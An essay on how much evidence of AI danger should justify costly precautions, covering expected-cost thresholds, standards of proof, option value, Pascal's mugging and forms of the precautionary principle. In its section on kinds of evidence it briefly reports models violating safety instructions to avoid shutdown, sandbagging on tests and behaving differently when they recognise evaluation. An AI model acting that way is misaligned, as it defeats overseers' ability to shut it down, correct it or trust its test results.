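# How much evidence of AI danger should justify costly precaution

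## The question and the terms needed to discuss it

Governments and AI companies face repeated proposals to guard against serious harm from AI, such as help with biological weapons or the loss of human control over AI systems. Most of these proposals would require giving something up, such as money for extensive tests or the release of a useful product. A costly precaution is a measure that requires giving up something substantial to guard against a possible harm, and its evidentiary threshold is the strength of evidence at which it becomes justified. Researchers, executives and officials disagree about where that threshold should lie for AI.

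### The evidence dilemma

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is a survey of the science that was written with advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. It calls the central difficulty the "evidence dilemma". AI systems become more capable within months, but researchers need much longer to collect and assess evidence about their effects. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that are ineffective or harmful, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave society exposed. The report's first edition, from 2025, described the dilemma more starkly in a passage reproduced in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). It said that early measures might prove unnecessary, but that waiting could "even make mitigation impossible" if capabilities leapt suddenly.

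Both choices can go wrong in ordinary ways. Some current rules, for example, place duties on developers according to how much computing power they used to train a model. Developers have since found that they can also improve a model's performance by letting it use more computing power to answer each question. Bengio and colleagues note that this may weaken rules that count only the power used in training. A government that wrote such a rule early may have chosen a measure that later mattered less.

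Waiting for evidence carries a particular risk with open-weight models, whose developers publish the files needed to run them. Anyone can download these files, and the developer cannot recall them. If strong evidence of danger arrives a month after publication, the developer can no longer withhold the files, which was the only measure certain to keep the model out of the wrong hands.

Evidence is delayed partly because developers cannot always predict what a new model will be able to do, and often cannot trace how it arrived at a particular output. It is also delayed because government specialists mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a body of 40 experts that the United Nations General Assembly established. The panel describes the same dilemma and calls it "serious but not insurmountable". Its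 suggested remedies include more realistic tests, methods for examining the inner workings of models, and the tracking of AI systems after release. Besides acting or waiting, a government can therefore pay to get the evidence sooner.

### Frontier models and AI agents

The AI models discussed here are computer programs that learn patterns from very large collections of text, images and other data instead of following hand-written rules. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time, so a model can lose the label within months. Developing one from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and only a handful of companies have done it. An AI agent is a system that uses a model and tools such as a web browser to plan and act towards a goal with little human oversight. For example, a chatbot can suggest a correction to a faulty program, while an agent can open the files,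 change the code, run it and try again until the program works. The person using an agent sees fewer of the steps, so they have less chance to intervene before a mistake does damage.

### False alarms and missed threats

A decision-maker raises a false alarm by acting against a danger that does not exist, and misses a threat by failing to act against one that does. If the evidence stays the same, reducing one of these errors usually increases the other.

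An invented example shows why. Suppose a regulator tests 100 new models, of which 10 could help someone build a weapon and 90 could not. The regulator can only tell them apart with a test that scores each model out of 100. The dangerous models tend to score higher, but the two groups overlap. If the regulator restricts every model that scores above 50, it catches 9 of the 10 dangerous models but also restricts 27 harmless ones, which makes 1 missed threat and 27 false alarms. If companies complain and the regulator raises the cut-off to 70, false alarms fall from 27 to 9, but missed threats rise from 1 to 4.

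Raising the cut-off can only take models off the restricted list, which means fewer false alarms if those models are harmless and more missed threats if they are dangerous. Lowering it has the opposite effect. To reduce both errors together, the regulator needs a test that better separates harmless models from dangerous ones, or it needs to use information it already has but has been ignoring. The best cut-off for a given test depends on how much worse one error is than the other, which the expected-cost rule in decision theory takes into account.

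Real decisions are harder than this because the people who make them often never find out which error they made. In 2025, several developers released new models with extra safeguards after their tests could not rule out that the models might help novices develop biological weapons. If no attack ever follows, the public record will not show whether the safeguards stopped one or there was nothing to stop. Missed threats are easier to recognise once the harm arrives, but that can take decades, as it did with tobacco and fossil fuels. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Hadfield-Menell, 2025) uses these two precedents to warn against setting the standard of evidence too high.

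### A ladder of precautions

The precautions under discussion differ greatly in cost. Five of them, listed roughly from least to most costly, are disclosure rules, mandatory testing, restricted release, delayed training and a coordinated slowdown.

Disclosure rules oblige companies to publish how they test and secure their models, and to report serious incidents to the authorities. Complying takes staff time and reveals some information that companies want to keep secret for commercial reasons and sometimes need to keep secret for security. According to Bengio and colleagues, China, the European Union and the United States have all begun to introduce such measures. Disclosure is unusual among the precautions on the ladder because it produces evidence, so a government can reasonably want it before forming a firm view on whether the danger is real.

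Under mandatory testing, a company has to check a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it, perhaps with outside auditors present. Testing costs money and, more importantly, delays the release. A company that delays may lose customers to a less careful competitor, although a law that applies to all of them reduces this risk. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that would include risk assessments, testing and auditing, and outside evaluators who work inside the companies. Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, a leading AI developer that competes in the market these rules would govern.

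Restricted release means that a developer withholds a finished model, offers it only to selected customers, or blocks some of its uses. The developer loses revenue, and the people who would have used the model lose its benefits. The UN panel reports that leading developers have begun to limit the release of models that exceed certain levels of risk, but they define those levels themselves and no outside body verifies them.

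Delayed training comes earlier, before the model exists. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported in November that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first stage of training and uses the most computing power. Anthropic wanted the time mainly to protect the model's files better and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as people intend. Amodei said that no security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the decision, and called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also plans to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research on more capable successors.

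A coordinated slowdown, in which several companies or countries agree to develop AI more slowly than they could, is at the top. It delays medical and scientific benefits. Governments that agree to one also face long negotiations and give up some freedom to set their own rules. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for such a slowdown, a smaller request than the slowdown itself.

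The order is only approximate, since a two-week delay at one company may well cost less than a testing law that covers a whole industry. Measures also differ in how easily they can be undone. A company can resume training after a pause, but a statute or a treaty may stay in force after the reasons for it are gone.

Still, precautions differ so much in cost that "enough evidence" has no meaning until the speaker says which precaution the evidence is supposed to justify. After the biological-weapons tests of 2025, for example, the developers treated their inability to rule out the danger as sufficient reason to add safeguards, but not to withhold the models, which they released. Asking whether that evidence was "strong enough" therefore raises at least two questions, and a person can consistently answer yes to one and no to the other.

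The same ambiguity appears in disputes between people who broadly agree that the danger is serious. Amodei favours slowing down but calls a stop or pause in AI development "infeasible and undesirable". Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wants a pause as soon as possible, followed by negotiations for an international slowdown. One of their main disagreements is over what each measure would achieve, and more evidence that AI is dangerous would not by itself settle it. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, while Lifland thinks this would take many years of slowdown.

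### Four kinds of evidence, and two things to find out

Evidence about AI danger comes in four main kinds:

- Forecasts are estimates, usually by experts, of how likely some future event is. They can cover dangers that do not exist yet, but nobody can check them until the time has passed.
- In a staged demonstration, researchers place a model in an artificial situation, or deliberately give it a harmful trait, and observe what it does. In experiments of this kind, according to the UN panel, AI systems have violated their safety instructions to avoid being shut down.
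- Capability tests measure whether a model can do something dangerous, or help a person to do it.
- Incidents are events outside the laboratory in which an AI system caused harm or came close to it. One is the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, which the evaluation group METR investigated in 2026.

Bengio and colleagues consider the evidence robust for some harms that are already happening, such as those from AI-generated media. For dangers that may come with more capable systems, researchers rely on modelling, controlled laboratory studies and theory. A government that accepted only evidence from real incidents would therefore have plenty about fraud with faked recordings but very little about a permanent loss of control over AI systems.

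Evidence also differs in whether it concerns a model's capabilities, meaning what it is able to do, or its propensities, meaning what it tends to do. A lock-picking test can show that a locksmith is able to open almost any front door in town, but not whether the locksmith burgles houses.

Whether a model's capabilities or its tendencies matter more depends on the danger. If the fear is that a criminal will misuse a model, the criminal supplies the bad intention, so the important facts are what the model can do and whether its safeguards hold. If the fear is that an AI system will act against the people in charge of it, both matter, because the system would have to be able to do serious damage and also tend to act in a way that causes it. Capability tests provide evidence about what the system can do. A staged demonstration can provide evidence about its tendencies, but a model that misbehaves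 once in an artificial setting may do so very rarely, or never, in ordinary use.

In practice, researchers cannot measure a model's capabilities entirely separately from its propensities. Some experiments have found models "sandbagging", or performing below their real ability on a test. This propensity makes a model's capabilities look smaller than they are. The UN panel adds that models may recognise when they are being tested (evaluation awareness), so good behaviour in a test may be a poor guide to behaviour elsewhere.

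Propensity is currently the harder of the two to measure. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that researchers have not yet agreed on how to measure how likely more powerful AI systems are to work against human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether a good score reflects a well-behaved model or one that learned in training to do well on such tests.

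## How the stakes set the amount of evidence needed

Even a small probability of fire justifies fitting a smoke alarm, because the alarm costs little and a fire could destroy the house. The amount of evidence needed to justify any precaution depends in the same way on what the precaution costs, how well it works and how bad the harm would be.

### The expected-cost rule

Suppose a government is considering a measure that costs C. If a danger is real, it will cause a loss L, and the measure would prevent a fraction e of that loss. The government puts the probability that the danger is real at p.

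Without the measure, the government faces an expected loss of pL, which is the loss multiplied by its probability. With the measure, it pays C for certain and still faces an expected loss of p(1 − e)L. The measure pays, on average, when C + p(1 − e)L is less than pL. Rearranging this gives the expected-cost rule:

p > C/(eL)

The right-hand side is the evidentiary threshold, expressed as a probability. Evidence is strong enough when it raises p above this threshold. How far it should raise p depends on the prior probability of the danger and the likelihood ratio of the evidence.

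Suppose a delay in AI development costs $10 billion and would halve a loss of $1 trillion. If the danger is real, the delay saves $500 billion, so it is worth the cost when the probability of the danger is above 10/500, or 2%. A disclosure rule that costs $50 million and would reduce the same loss by 1% saves $10 billion if the danger is real, so it is worth the cost when the probability is above 0.5%. The rule costs 1/200 as much as the delay, but its threshold is only four times lower because it saves one-fiftieth as much.

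A government that puts the probability at 1% should therefore adopt the disclosure rule but not the delay. At 5%, each measure is worth its cost when considered separately, and the delay has a far larger net benefit. The delay costs $10 billion and avoids an expected loss of $25 billion, while the disclosure rule costs $50 million and avoids an expected loss of $500 million.

These thresholds are only as reliable as the estimates behind them, and e is often the hardest to estimate because nobody can observe how a measure performs against a harm that has never happened. If the delay is equally likely to halve the loss or to achieve nothing, e averages 25% and the threshold doubles to 4%. If the delay also turns out to cost $30 billion, the threshold reaches 12%. Similarly, if the disclosure rule removes 0.1% of the loss instead of 1%, its threshold rises from 0.5% to 5%, and the cheaper measure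 would require more evidence than the delay did at the start.

When eL is smaller than C, the threshold is above 100%, so no evidence of danger can justify the measure. Much of the disagreement between Amodei and Lifland over a pause is about e.

The stakes can also justify a great deal of spending. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, begins with the roughly $10 million value that American policymakers place on a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of GDP per head. If the risk is spread over two decades, it could justify spending 5% of GDP a year, provided the spending works. Jones's fuller model supports spending at least 1% of GDP a year in most scenarios, without counting the welfare of future generations. For comparison, Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during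 the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

C is harder to estimate when the precaution means giving up the benefits of AI. In a slide presentation, Jones (2025) asks how large a one-off risk of AI killing everyone would be worth accepting in return for much faster economic growth. If every doubling of income adds the same amount to wellbeing, the answer is 33%. If extra income loses its value more quickly, the answer drops to 2% or less. It can rise back to 25% if AI also halves death rates, because a person who would otherwise die of cancer has less to lose. The acceptable risk varies more than tenfold with assumptions about what people gain from wealth and longer lives, even though the evidence about AI is the same in all three cases.

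### Standards of proof in law

Courts have used standards of proof for centuries. In the United States, most civil claims succeed if they are more likely than not to be true, while a criminal conviction requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

Both standards make sense as thresholds set by how bad each kind of error is. Let W be the harm of wrongly finding against a defendant and A the harm of wrongly letting one off. To minimize the expected harm from its errors, a court should find against the defendant when the probability of guilt is above W/(W + A). This threshold is 50% if the two errors are equally bad, and 10/11, or about 91%, if convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one. The expected-cost rule is the same formula. A false alarm wastes C and a missed threat forgoes a net saving of eL − C, so substituting these for W and A gives a threshold of C/(eL).

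Lawyers rarely defend their thresholds this way. In *Burden of Proof*, Kaplow (2012) found that courts and textbooks offer little justification for the 50% threshold in civil cases beyond asserting that mistakes in either direction are equally bad. They usually defend the criminal standard by pointing to the high stakes, but high stakes also make wrongful acquittals worse. Kaplow compares this with medicine, where it would be absurd to operate on everyone who is more likely than not to have a disease without asking how dangerous the operation is or what happens to untreated patients.

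Kaplow, however, does not think the formula above suits most trials. Punishing past acts mainly affects how people behave beforehand. The prospect of punishment deters harmful acts, and the fear of a mistaken verdict discourages harmless ones, so the best threshold depends on how strong these two effects are. The formula fits much better when an authority decides whether to permit something in future, such as a nuclear power plant. Kaplow concludes that the probability of harm needed to justify a refusal can then be very high if the activity is useful and can do little damage, or very low if it could do great damage. A driving examiner should be harder to satisfy when an applicant wants to drive lorries full of hazardous chemicals than when they want an ordinary licence.

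A decision about whether a company may release a frontier model is of this second, forward-looking kind. In the earlier example, a regulator tests 100 models, 10 of which are dangerous. Lowering the cut-off score from 70 to 50 restricts 3 more dangerous models and 18 more harmless ones. This is worth doing if the benefit of stopping one dangerous model is more than six times the harm of restricting a harmless one. If the regulator treated the models in each score range as a group and applied the civil standard, it would restrict none of them, because only 3 of the 21 models that score between 50 and 70 are dangerous, and only 6 of the 15 that score above 70.

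Other considerations favor a higher threshold than this arithmetic suggests. Kaplow notes that a government can concentrate its resources on political opponents, or even fabricate evidence against them, and that a demanding standard of proof makes this harder. A government that can block AI models on weak evidence could likewise use that power against a company it dislikes. Permission rules also affect what people invest in. A drug company, for example, has less reason to develop a treatment that regulators may refuse. Both effects belong in C, but a government budgeting for a testing law is unlikely to include them.

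### Whether scientists can leave the threshold to others

The expected-cost rule needs a probability, and governments usually ask scientists for it. Philosophers have disagreed since the 1950s about whether the work can be divided so that scientists only assess the evidence and politicians decide how much risk to accept.

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that the amount of evidence a scientist needs before accepting a hypothesis depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so the scientist has to decide when it is strong enough. Scientists should want more evidence that a drug is free of a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner also asked how sure the physicists of the Manhattan Project had been that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction,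 and why they had considered that sure enough. Philosophers now call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses at all. Suppose tests on a sample of polio vaccine make it probable, but not certain, that the whole batch is free of active virus. That probability might be high enough for a vet inoculating a pet monkey but too low for a doctor inoculating a child. A scientist who announces the batch is "safe" or "unsafe" will mislead one of them. If the scientist reports the probability instead, the doctor and the vet can each apply their own threshold.

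Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 90% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 90%, and had to decide that the evidence for that was strong enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities either. He admitted that this raised difficulties for his view, and that his view looked nothing like ordinary science, since physics textbooks state laws without giving a probability for each.

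A more practical objection is that scientists make many choices before they have any probability to report. *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000) examines a study of the industrial pollutant dioxin, published by the chemical company Dow in 1978. Researchers fed rats different doses for two years, then checked slides of their livers for tumours. Pathologists reread the slides in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency and in 1990 at the request of the paper industry, and each reading gave different tumour counts. The seven experts in 1990 could not agree on how to classify some slides, so they decided by majority vote. Maine relaxed its dioxin rules after that reading.

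A pathologist who counts every borderline growth as cancer makes dioxin look more dangerous, which may lead to needless costs for industry, while one who counts none makes it look safer, which may expose the public to harm. Hiding which rats had received dioxin would normally reduce this problem, but the livers of rats on the higher doses showed other signs of poisoning that any pathologist would recognise. More data would also help, but a two-year study of 200 rats already cost about $3 million.

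Douglas argues that values help scientists decide which errors to risk when the evidence is unclear, but never count as evidence that a hypothesis is true. The dioxin case supports this modest claim well. A politician who received only the final tumour count could not have known how the pathologists had classified the borderline slides.

The same thing happens when an AI developer reports that its tests "could not rule out" that a model would help a novice develop a biological weapon. Someone at the company has already decided how much doubt counts as failing to rule it out. Jeffrey's advice is still useful, because a government can use a reported probability whether it is considering a disclosure rule or a pause. But the government also needs to know how the testers handled unclear results.

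*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a version of Jeffrey's division of labour for certifying AI systems. A public authority first decides what probability of failure is acceptable, as aviation authorities do when they require flight controls to fail no more than once in a billion hours. Engineers then estimate an upper limit on the system's failure rate and compare it with the acceptable probability. This makes the main value judgement public, so voters and courts can dispute it. Other value judgements remain, including which failures to count. The method counts failures caused by small random changes to a system's inputs but leaves out deliberate attacks, so a system could pass and still be easy for a criminal to misuse.

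### The value of waiting

So far the choice has been between acting now and never acting. A government can also wait, learn more and decide later. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) showed that the option to wait can change the answer when one of the choices is irreversible. The standard example, worked through in the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, is a forest that a landowner could clear for farming. If the owner clears it now and later discovers that it contained valuable species, it is too late to save them. If the owner keeps it for now, both choices remain open. Clearing the forest now is therefore justified only if it is better than waiting, which is a stricter test than being better than keeping the forest for ever.

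Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, shows that the argument holds even for a decision-maker who is not unusually cautious and cares only about average results. Fisher also shows that the value of keeping the choice open is never negative. It is zero if the decision-maker would learn nothing by waiting.

The example of the $10 billion delay can also cover two periods. Suppose there is a 3% probability that the AI danger is real, the harm cannot occur within the next year, and researchers will know for certain by the end of that year whether the danger is real.

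| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Never act | $30.0 billion |
| Act now | $25.0 billion |
| Wait a year, if the measure will still remove half the loss | $15.3 billion |
| Wait a year, if the measure will by then remove only a tenth of the loss | $27.3 billion |
| Act now, with a measure that the government can lift after a year | $17.2 billion |

Acting now has an expected cost of $25 billion ($10 billion for the measure plus a 3% chance of the remaining $500 billion loss), compared with $30 billion for never acting. Waiting is cheaper still if the measure will work just as well in a year, because the government then pays the $10 billion only if the danger turns out to be real. The 97% chance of saving that money lowers the expected cost by $9.7 billion, which is also the most the government should pay for research that shows within the year whether the danger is real.

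Acting now is better if the measure would lose most of its effect during the wait, for example because a developer has published a dangerous model's files. If adopting the measure next year would remove only a tenth of the loss, waiting has an expected cost of $27.3 billion, which is more than the expected cost of acting now. With these numbers, the government should wait only if the measure would still remove at least about 18% of the loss next year.

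The last row assumes that the government can lift the measure after a year, having spent $2 billion, if the danger turns out not to be real. Acting now then costs only slightly more than waiting in the favourable case, and about $10 billion less in the unfavourable one. A government that does not know how quickly the measure will lose its effect therefore has a good reason to make it reversible or to write an expiry date into the law.

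People on both sides of the AI debate can use Arrow and Fisher's argument because they disagree about which step is irreversible. The argument favours holding a model back if its release is irreversible, and waiting to legislate if the law is. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Regulatory real options* treats the law as the irreversible step, on the grounds that governments rarely repeal regulations. The OECD chapter finds that both acting and waiting are irreversible in climate policy, since a country cannot recover money spent on cutting emissions or undo the warming that occurs while it waits.

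Whether to wait depends on which is likely to come first, knowledge or damage. For climate change, *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) concludes that waiting can be best if scientists learn quickly and the climate changes slowly. If they learn slowly and the climate could soon pass a point of no return, early action is worth more. The evidence dilemma makes AI look more like the second case, but this favours early action only if the measure would work now and would work less well later.

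*Quasi-Option Value* (Hanemann and Fisher, 1985) points out that the original argument assumes information arrives whether or not anyone goes ahead with the irreversible project. Some information about AI does arrive this way, such as laboratory results, but some comes only from use, when people find faults in a released model that its testers missed. Holding back every new model would slow this learning, while a limited release to selected customers would preserve some of it.

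The value of waiting is also easy to overrate. Few studies have measured it. The OECD describes one, on forests in Costa Rica, which found that the value of waiting mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth.

### Tiny probabilities of enormous losses

The expected-cost rule gives strange results when the possible loss is enormous. For the $10 billion delay, the threshold is 2% if the loss is $1 trillion, 0.002% if the loss is a thousand times greater, and 2 in 100 billion if it is a billion times greater. Estimates of the loss reach this size when they count all the people who might live in the future if humanity survives. Anyone can then seemingly justify any precaution, however costly, by describing a terrible enough outcome that nobody can prove impossible.

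Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, a name that comes from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. In a version by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks the mathematician Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back a much larger reward. Pascal is almost certain the man is lying, but the mugger keeps raising the promised reward until even a tiny chance that he is honest makes handing over the wallet the better bet.

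It is sometimes reasonable to act on a small chance of a large benefit. Jeffrey finds this reasoning in Plato's *Meno*, where Socrates argues that people should seek knowledge even if they may be unable to find it. If knowledge is worth a thousand times the effort of looking for it, looking is worthwhile when the chance of finding it is at least about one in a thousand. Jeffrey sees the same pattern in Pascal's wager, which holds that even a small chance that God exists is reason enough to live as a believer. These arguments give people a reason to act as if something were true, but they don't make it more likely to be true.

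One reply to the mugger is that people should trust an estimate less when it has less support. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, set out a mathematical version in 2011. Suppose that past measures have saved nothing on average, with a typical spread of $10 billion either way. A careful study of a new measure yields an estimate of $20 billion in savings, with a typical error of $10 billion. If the past savings and the study's error both follow bell curves, the best estimate gives the study and past experience equal weight and comes to $10 billion. For another measure, a speculative argument yields an estimate of $1 trillion, with a typical error of $1 trillion. This estimate is so unreliable that it gets almost no weight, and the combined figure is about $100 million.

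This is the most useful reply for policy, because it lets good evidence of an enormous danger count in full. But it depends on the bell curve, and if extreme outcomes are more common than that curve allows, as they are with deaths in wars and pandemics, the correct discount is smaller. A mugger can also raise the promised reward faster than the discount grows, unless the probability that he is honest falls at least as fast as the reward rises.

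Another reply is to cap how bad any outcome can count as being, which economists call bounding utility. If nothing counts as worse than a loss of $1,000 trillion, the threshold for the $10 billion delay can never fall below 0.002%, whatever the mugger says. But once a disaster is near the cap, extra victims hardly matter. A cap low enough to stop the mugger may leave almost no difference between a catastrophe that kills most people alive and one that kills everybody. Someone also has to choose the cap, and they cannot work it out from evidence.

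A simpler policy of ignoring any probability below some cut-off, such as one in a billion, would overlook small risks that add up when people take them many times. The aviation limit of one failure in a billion hours matters because airliners fly so many hours. An authority that treated the risk in each hour as zero would have no reason to set a limit.

The reasoning in Pascal's mugging can also be used against precaution. If a tiny chance that AI will destroy humanity can justify a slowdown, then a tiny chance that the slowdown will prevent AI from averting some other catastrophe can justify not slowing down. When both probabilities are guesses, multiplying them by enormous stakes does not show which expected loss is larger.

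These difficulties are most serious at probabilities such as one in a billion. Jones's calculation used 1% and did not depend on future generations, so a person can refuse to hand over the wallet and still support heavy spending on AI safety. That person needs some reason to believe the 1%, though, and people dispute whether anyone can estimate the probability of an unprecedented catastrophe so precisely. Some advocates of precaution avoid needing an estimate by choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad, however improbable that outcome is.

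## The precautionary principle and its critics

The precautionary principle is the idea that people should guard against a serious harm before anyone has proved it will happen. It is most attractive when nobody can put a reliable probability on the harm, which is also when the expected-cost rule is hardest to use. German environmental policy relied on a forerunner of the principle in the mid-1970s. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the legal scholar Sunstein noted that at least 14 international documents contained some version of it. These versions require very different amounts of evidence.

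### Three formulations

The best-known version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). It states that where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", a "lack of full scientific certainty shall not be used as a reason" for delaying "cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation". This rules out one excuse for inaction but does not require anyone to act. A government that refuses to cut pollution solely because the cuts are too expensive complies with it.

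In 1998, about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists met at Wingspread, in Wisconsin, and agreed on a stronger version of the precautionary principle than the Rio Declaration's. The Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Statement* calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity "raises threats of harm to human health or the environment", "even if some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically". It places the burden of proof on the proponent of the activity instead of the public. Unlike the Rio version, it covers minor and reversible harms and does not limit the remedy to cost-effective measures.

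Under the guidelines in the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000), officials may invoke the principle once they have identified a potentially dangerous effect and a scientific evaluation has given "reasonable grounds for concern" without settling how large the risk is. Any measure they take must be proportionate, meaning that it should achieve the level of protection politicians have chosen without going further or aiming at zero risk. Officials should look for less restrictive alternatives, such as tighter controls or provisional limits. A total ban may be disproportionate in some cases and the only possible response in others.

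The Commission also wants officials to compare the costs and benefits of acting with those of doing nothing, to treat similar risks alike, and to revise measures as the science improves. Protecting health counts for more than economic considerations in this comparison. The proportionality test requires a measure to match the level of safety a society has chosen, but it sets no rule for how much stronger the evidence should be for a ban than for a warning label.

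### The threshold inside each version

The philosopher Neil Manson found that every version of the principle contains a harm condition, a knowledge condition and a remedy. *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* (Turner and Hartzell, 2004) uses this scheme to look for gaps in the Wingspread version. The knowledge condition is the evidentiary threshold, since it specifies how much people must know about the link between an activity and a harm before the remedy applies.

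| Version | Harm condition | Knowledge condition | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio, 1992 | Serious or irreversible environmental damage | A threat, with less than full scientific certainty | No postponing of cost-effective measures because of uncertainty |
| Wingspread, 1998 | Any harm to health or the environment | A threat, with some causal links unproven | Precautionary measures, with the burden of proof on the proponent |
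| European Commission, 2000 | Effects that may breach the chosen level of protection | An identified effect and reasonable grounds for concern after a scientific evaluation | Anything from research to a ban, subject to proportionality |

The Rio version only bars governments from insisting on full certainty, so a government that insisted on 95% confidence would still comply. The Wingspread threshold is much lower, but nobody can say exactly how low because the statement does not define a "threat". On the weakest reading, the slightest sign of any harm is enough, and every risky activity qualifies. Turner and Hartzell consider a stricter reading, which requires some preliminary evidence that the activity would cause the harm and some reason to think the harm would be severe. This reading raises what they call the threshold problem, which is that nobody has said how much preliminary evidence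 is enough. If a lot is required, the principle no longer covers the uncertain dangers it was written for.

The Commission sets the highest threshold of the three because it expects a scientific evaluation as complete as possible. But it does not require the evaluation to produce a probability, and it says officials should take account of a minority scientific view if the scientists who hold it are credible.

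These differences would matter if tests of a frontier model "could not rule out" that it would help a novice develop a biological weapon. If governments extended the Rio version to AI, the developer could not use the inconclusive result to refuse cheap safeguards. Under the Wingspread version, the developer would have to show that the model was safe. The Commission's guidelines would let officials require safeguards, but only after comparing the costs and looking for milder options.

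Sunstein accepts the weak versions as truisms that are useful against people who demand certainty. In a 1998 survey, nearly one-fifth of Americans agreed that nobody should take costly steps on global warming until its seriousness was certain, and the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries delayed regulation for decades by pointing to gaps in the science. For Sunstein, the remaining task is to match the response to the evidence, so that weak evidence leads to research, somewhat stronger evidence to public disclosure, and still stronger evidence to regulatory controls.

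The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes Alan Randall's view that a remedy should need less evidence to justify it if it is likely to produce more evidence. This favours disclosure and testing over a ban, which would end some of the research that could show whether the ban was necessary.

### Sunstein's objection

The strong version of the precautionary principle, which Sunstein attacks, would require governments to regulate anything that might endanger people or the environment, however speculative the evidence and however high the cost. Critics usually object that this would be ruinously expensive, but Sunstein thinks the problem is worse, because precautions carry risks of their own. If a possible risk is enough to forbid an activity, it is also enough to forbid regulating it, so the principle rules out every option, including doing nothing.

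For example, arsenic in American drinking water might, in the worst case, have killed more than 100 people a year under the old limit of 50 parts per billion. The proposed limit of 10 parts per billion would cost over $200 million a year and might save as few as five lives a year. The head of the US Environmental Protection Agency also feared that the expense would force some water companies to close, leaving their customers to dig private wells with even more arsenic in them. A regulator who wanted to avoid every possible risk of arsenic poisoning could therefore neither keep the old limit nor adopt the new one.

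Long drug trials raise a similar difficulty. They protect patients from dangerous drugs, but some people die waiting for drugs that work. If AI more advanced than today's would speed up medical research, banning it would lead to such deaths on a larger scale. The strong version of the precautionary principle forbids both developing advanced AI and banning it, because people might die either way.

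Sunstein suggests that people overlook this conflict because they notice only some of the risks. They dislike losing what they have more than they value new gains, and they tend to think of nature as benign and new technology as dangerous. A patient harmed by an AI system would therefore attract more attention than one who died because nobody had developed a treatment.

Defenders reply that this strong version is a straw man. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that most formulations cover only severe dangers, and that the risks of acting and of not acting are seldom equally large. They are right about the Rio version and the Commission's guidelines. But a European environmental conference did endorse the strong version in the 1990s, declaring that if an activity's worst case is serious enough, "even a small amount of doubt" about its safety is sufficient to stop it. Sunstein's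 objection defeats that declaration and the Wingspread version on its weakest reading. It does not defeat the other versions, but it is a reason to count the risks of both acting and not acting when applying them.

In *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, Sachs defends the strong principle as a rule about who must produce the evidence. Under this rule, firms must research the dangers of their products before any harm occurs, and regulators can still weigh trade-offs and accept some risk. The European Union already works this way for medicines, pesticides and food additives. For other products, the authorities decide case by case whether producers must prove there is no danger, according to EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, an official summary of EU policy.

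Shifting the burden of proof gives companies a reason to investigate dangers they might otherwise prefer not to know about. It works best when a good test exists. A drug company can run a clinical trial, but AI researchers have not agreed on how to measure whether a more powerful system would work against human control. If a regulator demanded proof today that a system would not do so, no developer could supply it, and the rule would in effect be a ban.

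### Gardiner and the worst case

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner avoids Sunstein's objection by restricting the principle to particular cases. Gardiner's starting point is maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Suppose option A brings either $100 or a bullet, option B brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist, and nobody knows the probabilities. Maximin selects B, which seems sensible. As a general rule, however, it is far too cautious, since it would reject an enormous likely gain to avoid a slightly worse outcome. In 2006 Gardiner therefore proposed using it only under four conditions, the first three of which come from the political philosopher John Rawls:

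- Nobody can give reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
- The people deciding care little about what they could gain beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
- The options that they reject could have unacceptable outcomes.
- The outcomes are realistic.

A ban on advanced AI satisfies some of these conditions better than others. Human extinction is unacceptable. In a later paper, *‘We simply do not know’*, Sunstein doubts that anyone has a basis for saying whether the probability of horrific harm from AI within 50 years is 10% or 60%. But there is dispute about whether the evidence shows that extinction is a realistic outcome. Gardiner's version does not require a probability, but it still requires enough evidence to show that the outcome is realistic.

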